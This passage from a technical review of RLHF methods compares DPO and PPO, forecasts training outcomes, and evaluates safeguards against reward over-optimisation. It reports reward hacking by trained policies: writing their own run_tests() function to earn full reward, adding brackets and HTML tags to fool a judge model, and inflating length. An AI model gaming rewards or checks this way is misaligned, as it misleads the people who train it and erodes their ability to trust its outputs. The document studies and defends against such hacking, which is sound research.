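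Their most striking result is in programming contests, where a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of problems with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples. The 16.4% they compare it with is from AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system, not from DPO. Shi and colleagues also count some of the study's results as evidence about a perfect reward signal, and such evidence is weak support for conclusions about a learned one.

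In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison for this purpose. They trained Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on each of five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward models on the same pairs they used for DPO. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8.

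| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. Changing the dataset moved DPO's score by as much as 6.3 points. A team with mediocre preference data would gain far more from better preference pairs than from switching to PPO.

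The averages also hide large differences between skills. PPO led DPO by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. It led by 2.3 points in safety, but all of that lead came from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. Across the other four datasets, PPO trailed by 0.2 points.

A better reward model improved best-of-n more than it improved PPO's average score. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the best-of-n gain from 5.8 to 10.3 points. Under PPO, the average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, although accuracy on school mathematics problems improved from 53% to 58%.

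Later work makes it harder to rank the two families of methods. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms on Reddit summarisation and on helpfulness and harmlessness, tuning each extensively. It used a 2-billion-parameter reward model and a rule-based one. The consistently strong methods were two direct methods (IPO and DPO), two reinforcement learning algorithms (REINFORCE and GRPO) and best-of-n, which doesn't train the policy. PPO was not among them. At least on these two well-studied tasks, careful tuning seems to matter more than the choice of family.

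### Online DPO separates the data from the algorithm

PPO uses a different algorithm from DPO and also trains on fresh responses from the policy, so if PPO wins, we can't tell which difference mattered. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss and changes only the data. The policy generates new responses, a reward model or another judge picks the better and worse ones, and DPO trains on those pairs.

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO in a controlled test with Pythia models and Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy from the same checkpoint on the same human comparisons. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They used the same loss, settings and number of training steps for offline and online DPO.

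Online DPO won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the number of human comparisons fell. Applying online DPO to the offline DPO policy also improved it, without new human labels. Fresh data labelled by a reward model can therefore produce a large gain without PPO.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) also found a clear advantage for online methods, and concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data alone explains it. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing good responses. This is consistent with the weak correlation between implicit accuracy and win rate in DPO runs.

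The fresh labels contain no new human information. Swamy and colleagues propose that the gain arises because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their account, the reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and the second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while offline DPO has to search among all policies. In support, they found that a reward model was better at predicting held-out preferences and picking winners in best-of-n than an implicit reward trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs.

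They then looked for tasks where the advantage should disappear. For two-word summaries, where writing a summary is barely harder than judging one, online DPO improved the offline policy by about 1 point at most. They also tried a reward that measures word overlap with a human-written summary, which a model can predict only if it knows that summary. Online DPO didn't improve the policy on this task, but another pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

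Both results fit their explanation, but also fit others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the offline pairs probably cover them much better. With the word-overlap reward, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to label fresh samples. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of when online data stops helping than of why it helps.

Another of their controls is more useful for deciding whether to train a reward model. They built a dataset entirely from the starting policy's own summaries and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Online DPO from the starting policy did no better than offline DPO. This makes sense because the reward model was only relabelling the kind of response GPT-4o had already labelled. But online DPO starting from the offline DPO policy still brought an improvement, so the reward model became useful once the policy had moved away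 from the responses in the dataset.

Shi and colleagues use the term "online DPO" for a more expensive method. Their theory assumes that the labels on the fresh pairs follow people's true preferences rather than a reward model's predictions. They prove that this version can beat both offline DPO and reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy are equally limited, because the new labels concentrate on responses the policy now gives. This supports collecting more human comparisons, but the result doesn't carry over to labels from a reward model trained on the old comparisons.

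### Which route to take

Offline DPO is the sensible first choice for a team whose preference pairs come from its own starting policy, because the labels already cover the responses that the first round of training will change. DPO also needs little compute, and Lambert notes that computing the reference policy's log-probabilities once in advance halves peak memory. This makes it practical to try several datasets and values of beta, and Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that most of that effort should go into choosing the dataset.

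Offline training on pairs from other models can teach the policy things it would never find by sampling, if the preferred responses are much better than anything it writes. But these pairs contain little information about the policy's own mistakes, and training a reward model on them doesn't solve this, as the experiment by Razin, Wang and colleagues showed. The team should collect on-policy comparisons before it chooses either route.

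After a round of DPO, the team can test whether a reward model would help. It samples pairs of responses from the new policy, has experts label a few hundred of them, and measures how often the reward model and the policy's implicit reward each pick the better response. If the reward model is clearly more accurate, its labels can probably improve the policy further. If the two are about equal, the team has little reason to expect a gain from using the reward model and would do better to spend its budget on new human labels.

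How much the policy has to change matters too. For a change of tone or format, one round of training on existing pairs may be enough. Larger changes lead the policy to produce responses that the original pairs don't cover, so it needs new labels. Swamy and colleagues predict that online methods will have an even larger advantage on tasks with many steps, but they didn't test this.

Online DPO is a useful intermediate step for a team that can't yet run PPO reliably. It needs no critic, and the team can finish sampling before training starts. It doesn't save much generation, since 25 samples for each of 12,000 prompts come to 300,000 responses, about as many as in the 600-step RLOO runs described earlier. It uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model whose scores are nearly flat doesn't slow it down. But when a prompt's top and bottom scores differ only by noise, the resulting pair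 counts as much in training as one with a real difference, so the team should again drop such prompts.

Repeated rounds of online DPO carry the same risk as reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues used repeated rounds to train the fiction policy that opened nearly every story with the same line. A single round, with an independent comparison of the policy before and after, is much safer. If the reward model's labels don't improve the policy in that round, a team has little reason to build a full reinforcement learning system around the same reward model.

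## Can the result of a training run be forecast before it starts?

A team can use a few thousand sampled responses and their scores to forecast which way a policy will start to move, without training anything. Forecasts of quality later in the run are much less reliable, so the team still needs a short pilot run, judged by something other than the reward model.

### A forecast from samples and scores

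Teams often change a reward model partway through a project, by adding a length penalty, retraining it on more labels or replacing it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues predict what such a change will do to the policy. Take any feature f that can be measured on a response, such as its number of headers, and let Δr be the response's new score minus its old one. The predicted change in the feature's average is

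$$\Delta\,\mathrm{mean}(f) \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\right]$$

Cov_x is the covariance over the policy's responses to one prompt, and the expectation averages it over prompts. The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to get higher reward. Early in training, κ is roughly the step size times the number of steps.

The formula follows from one small policy update:

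1. The update multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηA), where η is a small step size and A is the advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.
2. For small η, the new probability is about π(y)(1 + ηA(y)), because the advantage averages zero.
3. The average of f therefore changes by η times the average of f × A, which equals η Cov(f, A).
4. The advantage is the reward minus the prompt's mean reward. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a covariance, so the change is η Cov(f, r).
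5. The new reward model gives η Cov(f, r_new) and the old one η Cov(f, r_old). The difference is η Cov(f, Δr).

Suppose a policy gives four equally likely responses to a prompt, with 0, 2, 4 and 6 headers, and the edit changes their rewards by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The average number of headers is 3 and the average reward change is 0, so the covariance is

$$\frac{(-3)(-0.3)+(-1)(-0.1)+(1)(0.1)+(3)(0.3)}{4}=0.5$$

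The average number of headers should increase. With η at 0.1, one update against the new reward model leaves it about 0.05 higher than one update against the old model would.

The covariance has to be computed within each prompt because training only compares responses to the same prompt. If a new reward model adds 1 to the reward for every answer to a coding question, and coding answers have more headers than others, headers and reward changes covary across the whole dataset. But the change doesn't push the policy towards headers, because the differences in reward between coding answers stay the same.

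A team planning its first run has no old reward model to compare with the new one. It can still use step 4 by calculating the covariance of each feature with the reward itself. The KL penalty doesn't affect the first training step because the policy and the reference policy are still identical.

### How well the forecast worked

To test the formula, Wang, Zhang and colleagues started with six policies already trained for 600 steps in the testbed that Wang, Du and colleagues built. They made eight edited reward models that gave higher or lower rewards for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth, the placebo, was retrained the same way with no intended change. Training each policy against each of the nine reward models gave 54 runs of 200 steps. The researchers fixed every forecast before these runs, using 16 responses from each starting policy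 to each of 200 prompts.

Under two of the eight edits, which raised the reward for summaries and lowered it for headers, response length grew out of control. By step 200, 48% and 30% of responses had hit the 1,024-token limit, compared with 2% to 3% under the placebo. The researchers excluded both edits under a rule they had set in advance. Excluding them didn't make the main result look better, but a team would want warning of this kind of failure.

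The remaining six edits and four features give 24 possible changes. For 20 of these, the forecast direction was the same for all six parents, and all 20 directions were right. Direction is a fairly easy test, since a larger reward for headers should produce more headers, and a simpler forecast also got all 20 right. Forecasting the size of the changes is harder. For headers, list markers and length, the covariance explained 82% of the squared change, measured in standard deviations.

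The simpler forecast explained only 50%. It deletes a feature from responses, measures how far the score drops, and combines these drops with how often the features occur together. The two forecasts did about equally well on formatting, but the simpler one explained only 7% of the change in length, while the covariance forecast explained 84%. An edit that increased the reward for headers also raised the scores of the longer responses that contained them, and deleting the headers can't reveal that effect. Matched pairs that differ in one feature are therefore good for finding which features a reward model scores highly, but a team should forecast the policy's behaviour from whole responses.

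The researchers also fitted the coefficients behind the 82% to the same runs, which raises the figure. With those coefficients frozen, they forecast the effect of three real upgrades, each of which replaced a reward model trained on 3,000 pairs with one trained on 20,000 or 80,000. The forecast explained 66% of the change and got all seven stable directions right. The 66% is the better guide to what a team could expect, though only for a similar setup, since every policy had 1.7 billion parameters.

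The forecast needs only 3,200 responses per policy, about 3% of the number in one 200-step run. For GRPO, the team should first divide each score by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, as the algorithm does.

### Where the forecast runs out

The same formula can forecast quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the feature with unbacked reward, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, with both measured in standard deviations. The table shows the change in unbacked reward relative to the placebo. The forecast column is the covariance, so only the order and signs of its values matter.

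| Headers | List markers | Summaries | Forecast | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays more | Pays less | Pays more | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Pays more | Pays less | Pays less | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| Pays more | Pays more | Pays more | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Pays more | Pays more | Pays less | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| Pays less | Pays less | Pays less | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
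| Pays less | Pays more | Pays less | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six edits closely matched the actual one, with a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.94. By the end of the run, the correlation was −0.77. The edit in the last row ranked first in the forecast and at step 30, but last at the end.

Actually running the edits for 30 steps would have predicted the final ranking no better, because the ranking observed at that point also had a correlation of −0.77 with the final one. Almost all of the late change was in the gold reward. The original reward model's score moved by at most 0.02 standard deviations under any edit, so a team watching only that score would have missed the change.

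All three real upgrades reduced unbacked reward both early and at step 200, and the sizes of the reductions ranked as forecast at both points. The upgrade to 80,000 pairs reduced it by 0.10 standard deviations early and by 0.38 at the end. Three items fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so the ranking is weak evidence on its own, but over steps 20 to 30 the effects were also more than twice as large as those of any of the six artificial edits. The effect of a big improvement in the reward model is probably safer to forecast than the effect of a small adjustment to what it rewards.

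The formula is exact only for a very small update, and each update changes the responses that the team used to calculate the covariance. In later analyses, the edits with the largest late rise in unbacked reward tended to be those that had moved the policy furthest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the covariance after 400 steps in a separate set of runs. For an edit that reduced the reward for formatting, the push away from formatting had doubled at one KL penalty weight and reversed at another. They recommend repeating the calculation at a checkpoint, but they can't yet predict these changes before training.

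Forecasts of unbacked reward can also be more accurate than forecasts of quality. For 13 earlier modifications to the reward, such as length penalties, the formula ranked the changes in unbacked reward at step 100 with a correlation of 0.97, but the changes in gold reward with a correlation of only 0.40. The formula can therefore identify a modification that limits unbacked reward without showing that the modification improves the answers.

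### Simulating when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast the training step at which at least half of a policy's responses exploit a loophole. They recorded 325 runs of GRPO on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most of the runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() that would check the solution, but didn't show it. The policy could write its own version and earn full reward for code that passed it. A detector labelled every response as correct, a hack or neither.

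The simulator stores the probabilities of the three labels for each problem instead of training a language model. At each simulated step, it draws labels for a batch of problems, then adjusts the probabilities on all problems using effects learned from real runs. Rewarding a hack on one problem can therefore make hacks on others more likely. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range for when hacks take over.

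Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then forecast eight training recipes for the larger one. Their forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Predictions based on five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5% when tested on another five, because onset varies so much from run to run. One recipe had zero error for both methods, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and all received the last step as their onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

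The initial hacking rate didn't determine when hacking took over. A policy that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach that point. Sampling more responses per problem made hacking take over earlier, as did putting easy problems first. Four problem orders that the researchers chose using the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four ordinary orders. The delay allows more training before hacking takes over, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

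Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a closer link between an exploit's starting rate and how fast it spreads during training. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and in half of them by step 11, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. These runs differed only in the rewarded word, whereas Deng and colleagues also changed the model and the recipe. The starting rate can therefore help compare exploits within one planned run, but not compare recipes.

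SimHack uses less compute than real runs only if a team wants to compare many recipes. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took 49. To estimate the starting probabilities, the researchers also sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or about a million responses, compared with an average of 59,000 in a training run. A team has to do this sampling only once for each starting policy.

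All of this concerns verifiable rewards with a detector that labels each hack. A learned reward usually has no such detector, and its failures are often matters of degree, such as an answer that is somewhat too long. The method is untested on learned rewards.

### Extrapolating from the start of a run

A team can also start the run and extrapolate from its early results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a policy solved. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. That forecast used half of the run, which is much more than a pilot would use, and the fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the curve unstable. Some methods that looked better with little compute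 were worse with more.

Their curve rises towards a ceiling and never falls. That suits a reward that checks the answer, but it can't represent over-optimisation. With a learned reward, a curve that fits the proxy reward well would only predict further increases in that reward.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts made from the first 20% of each of 682 real runs of several kinds. They gave language models the early curve, the settings and parts of the code. On reinforcement learning curves, the best model's typical error was 57% of the error from assuming that the curve would stay at its last observed value. For the best curve-fitting method in their main comparison, the figure was 87%. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance, which is the forecast a team most needs.

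### Designing a pilot run

A pilot should use the same starting policy, reward model and settings as the planned run, with prompts drawn at random from the full set. If the planned run starts with easy prompts, a pilot on the first part of the dataset would miss the harder ones. Task difficulty affected reward hacking in Prime Intellect's experiments, where the hidden word took 58 to 77 steps to appear in half of the responses when the policy could gradually improve at the visible task, but 38 steps when it could almost never complete the task.

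Every ten steps, the team should sample responses to a few hundred held-out prompts and record:

- the proxy reward and an independent score for quality on the same responses
- the KL divergence from the starting policy
- average length and the share of responses that hit the length limit
- the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt
- the rates of any behaviours that the best-of-n test or the covariance forecast flagged
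- the responses themselves, so that the team can check for other behaviours later.

Checking every 50 steps would be too infrequent, because in Prime Intellect's runs the hidden word went from almost absent to appearing in about half of the responses in roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeover, so it was almost useless as an early warning.

The independent score can come from a stronger model, preferably from another family, as long as training never uses it. At the end, people or a judge model should compare the pilot's responses with the starting policy's on about 500 prompts, as in the best-of-n test. If the team uses a judge model, it should first test the judge against expert labels, and it should show the judge each pair in both orders. Judge errors make the gain look smaller. If a judge is right 85% of the time, a true win rate of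 60% appears as 57%.

Thirty steps is too short, as the reversed rankings show, and it is also too short for choosing the weight of the KL penalty, beta. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues increased the reward model's score for formatting, the policy at first added 0.12 to 0.15 formatting elements per step, whatever the weight. The weight's effect appeared later, when the increase levelled off at 7.4 elements with beta at 0.0025 and 3.9 with beta at 0.01. With the lower beta, the policy took about 125 steps to reach 95% of that level.

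In a similar setup, 200 steps is a reasonable minimum for a pilot run. The 54 runs of that length took about 14 GPU-hours each. In other setups, the KL divergence and the proxy reward are better guides than the number of steps, because learning rates and batch sizes differ. A pilot is evidence only about the range of KL divergence and proxy reward that it reached. If the main run will go much further, at least one pilot should too, perhaps with a smaller policy from the same family.

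Three seeds are enough to show whether an average gain is larger than the variation between runs, but too few to rule out an occasional collapse. If a third of all runs go wrong, three pilot runs will all go well 30% of the time, and it takes eight to bring that below 5%. The 23.5% error from five real runs in SimHack also shows that a few seeds can give a poor estimate of when a failure happens.

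### What a clean pilot can miss

A pilot can end before the gold reward starts to fall. In the run by Wang, Du and colleagues where the gold reward peaked at step 370, even a 200-step pilot would have shown steady improvement.

A sample of ordinary size can easily miss a rare behaviour. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories before training, so a check of 500 stories would have missed it 45% of the time. By step 100, the word appeared in 47.7% of stories, and that share was still rising.

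Finding no cases of an exploit in thousands of samples is weak evidence that it will stay rare. EleutherAI, a research group, fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of coding exploits and tested it on other kinds. Four of these kinds never appeared in about 4,000 attempts at each of the first three checkpoints tested, but later succeeded in 44% of attempts. This was supervised training on related exploits, so we can infer little from it about how fast reinforcement learning would find them.

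EleutherAI also tried to estimate these small probabilities by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 100 to 100,000. The upward trend in the estimates did identify which exploits would emerge, but mostly by distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. The researchers consider that too easy a test.

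A pilot on a cheaper model from another family may also mislead. In other experiments, EleutherAI found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily from supervised training on some exploits to using others. A Qwen pilot that showed no hacking would therefore have been poor evidence about GPT-OSS. SimHack did carry over from a smaller model to a larger one, but both were Qwen3 models facing the same loophole.

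## What limits a policy's exploitation of the reward model during training?

Some failures appear only after hundreds of steps, so the main run needs safeguards even after a pilot that showed no problems. A team can limit how far the policy moves, make the reward harder to exploit, or give less weight to updates based on unreliable scores. Each approach has reduced exploitation in experiments but has a known failure, so the team also needs an independent measure of quality and a rule for ending the run.

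### Limiting the distance

A KL budget caps the KL divergence instead of penalising it, and the policy maximises the learned reward within that limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the two methods are equivalent if beta matches the budget. In the earlier example with responses A and B, a beta of 0.5 gave a KL divergence of 1.58 nats, so a budget of 1.58 nats leads to the same policy.

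Nobody knows in advance what distance a given beta will produce, and the policies that Wang, Du and colleagues trained with the same beta ended up at very different distances. A team can keep a run near a budget by raising beta when the measured KL divergence is above the budget and lowering it when the divergence is below. This controls the distance better, but it is also the setup where Kwa and colleagues were most worried about heavy-tailed errors.

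Neither limit corrects the reward, so training still maximises the same flawed score over a smaller set of policies. KL divergence is also a poor guide to where the score is reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared the KL penalty with a method that keeps the policy to responses like those in the reward model's training data. Their method avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences than those at which the penalty failed.

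### Whether the penalty does more than early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping, so a team that stops at the right time would not need the penalty. Lambert disagrees, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence.

A newer experiment supports the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen policies on AlpacaFarm prompts with and without the penalty, and stopped every run early based on that run's win rate during training. If the penalty only imitated early stopping, the results should have been about the same. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the policy's responses to reference responses.

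| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers picked the best of several penalty weights for each size, and the runs without a penalty had no weight to tune. They also compared the best checkpoints, whereas Gao and colleagues compared gold reward at equal KL divergence for a single pairing of policy and reward model. The penalty may help partly by slowing the run, which makes it more likely that a check falls near the policy's peak.

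Several recent large training runs dropped the penalty, but they used rule-based rewards, and the case for dropping it doesn't apply to learned rewards. When a rule checked answers to school mathematics problems, Ackermann and colleagues' smallest policy reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. They then replaced the rule with a small judge model that was given the correct answers. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with a penalty. Policies had learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags.

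The route a policy takes during training also seems to matter. A reference reset periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy, so the penalty restarts from zero. Each round between resets multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/beta), so ten rounds have the same optimum as one round with a tenth of the beta. On Reddit summaries, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed penalty weight that the researchers tried matched this, although a weaker penalty should have done as well if only the optimum mattered. On the AlpacaFarm prompts, resets had no consistent advantage. A team that uses resets should keep measuring the KL divergence from the original policy, because the penalty no longer limits it.

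With a learned reward, then, a modest KL penalty is a sensible default, but it doesn't replace a decision about when to stop.

### Ensembles of reward models

An exploit that works on one reward model may not work on another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tested three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

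Suppose the five models score an exploit at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.8, and all of them score an honest response at 1.4.

| Rule | Exploit | Honest response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.99 | 1.40 |

The mean favours the exploit because a single mistaken model can raise it. The other two rules favour the honest response.

Coste and colleagues used reward models of 44 million parameters and flipped a quarter of the labels. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, neither the lowest-score rule nor the variance rule led to over-optimisation, and the final gold reward was about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With PPO, both rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality.

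Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. If all five models scored the exploit at 3.8, every rule for combining their scores would choose it. Eisenstein and colleagues showed in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that this happens with real reward models. Ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the policy can still exploit misleading features that all the members reward. Members that share pretraining tend to share errors, and changing the fine-tuning seed does little to prevent this.

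Later results are less favourable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared an ensemble using the variance rule with ordinary training against one reward model. On summarisation, the ensemble did worse with all four policies. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, for example, its win rate was 38.1%, compared with 63.6% for the single model. On AlpacaFarm prompts the ensemble did better, but only because ordinary training made the policies worse, while the ensemble left them about where they began. Each ensemble had three smaller reward models, to keep the total size comparable, which probably hurt its results. A team with a fixed amount of memory may therefore do better with one large reward model than with several small ones.

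Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) reduce the compute needed by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model's internal representations in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Retraining the reward model on fresh responses addresses shared errors more directly because it adds labels where the errors occur.

### Pessimistic and reshaped rewards

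A pessimistic reward model gives low scores to responses that the labels don't support. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make an ordinary reward model pessimistic by repeating three steps:

1. Draw 64 responses to each prompt and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower the scores of these winners relative to the reference policy's responses.
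3. At the same time, keep fitting the preference labels.

If the labels show that a winner is good, lowering its score makes the reward model fit the labels worse, so the score stays high. If the winner is unlike anything in the data, lowering its score doesn't worsen the fit, so the score falls.

They tested the method with PPO on Reddit summaries, using 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. A judge model compared the results with human-written summaries.

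| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, pessimism prevented a collapse. It also let the policy move 114 nats without losing quality, which is further evidence that distance alone doesn't cause the harm. But pessimism didn't clearly improve on the KL penalty on this task. The best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a penalty, and using both safeguards was worse than using either alone. The method's theoretical guarantee applies only to policies that the preference data covers, so pessimism can't make up for missing data.

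A simple way to limit exploitation is to transform the reward model's scores before using them to train the policy. A cap removes the incentive to push a score beyond a chosen level. A smoother alternative is to use the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's response would beat a fixed reference response as the reward. Raising the response's score from equal to the reference's to 2 points above it then increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, while the next 2 points add only 0.10. Both methods limit how much the policy can gain from one extreme error in the reward model's scores.

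Reshaping of this kind can't correct a wrong ranking. If a padded answer scores above a better short one, it still will afterwards, unless both hit the cap. Reshaping also flattens the top of the scale, so good responses get nearly equal rewards and the policy learns more slowly from the differences between them. A cap is a simple guard against extreme scores, but it offers little protection from ordinary biases such as a preference for formatting.

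### Discounting unreliable updates

In GRPO and similar algorithms, a reward model error that puts a response on the wrong side of the group's average makes the update push in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses for which a small change to the reward model would reverse the direction of the update.

A reward model computes its score by turning the response into a long list of numbers, its features, and taking a weighted sum of them. The method asks how much those weights would have to change before the advantage switched sign:

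$$\Delta = \frac{|\text{advantage}|}{\text{distance of the response's features from the group's average}}$$

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average, so their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the method multiplies the first advantage by 0.6 and the second by −1. The second response is so unusual that a tiny change to the reward model could put it below average, so the update makes it less likely instead of more. In one experiment, ε was high enough to reverse the updates for 40% of the responses in each batch.

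The table gives win rates against reference responses.

| Task and policy | Before training | GRPO variant | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

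SignCert-PO's gains were largest where ordinary training did badly. With the smallest Pythia policy, even perfect early stopping wouldn't have closed the gap, because ordinary training's gold reward peaked at about 100 nats, still below SignCert-PO's final level. SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time. However, the researchers chose every method's settings using the same gold model that produced their reported results, so a team without such a model should expect smaller gains.

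SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. When the researchers cut the penalty weight to 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the method. The method also weakens only updates that depend on fragile judgements. If a reward model scores invented details far higher than an admission of ignorance, no small change to the model reverses the sign, and the update goes ahead at nearly full strength.

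Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularisation also acts on the update. It penalises the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks where a small change to the policy would greatly lower the reward. They argue that such peaks are often errors in the reward model. On the AlpacaFarm prompts, the 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose to 59.2% with this method, compared with 52.8% with the KL penalty. They warn that the method could steer a policy towards an error that is broad and flat, though they never observed this.

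### Audits during training

A team with a better but more expensive measure of quality can use it on a small share of the training samples. Wang, Du and colleagues tested such audits in their setup with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model. Most responses earned the proxy reward as usual. An audited response earned its gold reward instead, minus a fine if its unbacked reward (the proxy reward minus the gold reward) exceeded a tolerance:

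$$\text{audited reward} = \text{gold} - F \times \max(0,\ \text{unbacked reward} - \text{tolerance})$$

They set the tolerance so that 90% of the starting policy's responses fell below it. They then varied the audit probability and the fine rate F together, keeping their product at 1, to test whether frequent small fines work better than rare large ones.

Suppose a response has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 1, and the tolerance is 0.5. With F at 5, an audit changes the response's reward to 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5. With F at 50, the reward becomes −24. If audits happen 20% of the time with F at 5 and 2% of the time with F at 50, the average fine is 0.5 in both cases.

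The researchers judged the final policies by how often two Gemma models preferred their responses to the starting policy's.

| Condition | Samples audited | Judges' win rate | Capture index | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 66.6% | 0.41 | 424 |
| Rare, severe (F = 50) | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 | 479 |
| Intermediate (F = 20) | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 | 416 |
| Frequent, mild (F = 5) | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 | 504 |
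| Audits without fines | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 | 423 |
| Targeted audits (F = 20) | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 | 470 |
| Gold reward only | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 | 525 |
| Length penalty | 0 | 60.4% | 0.60 | 152 |
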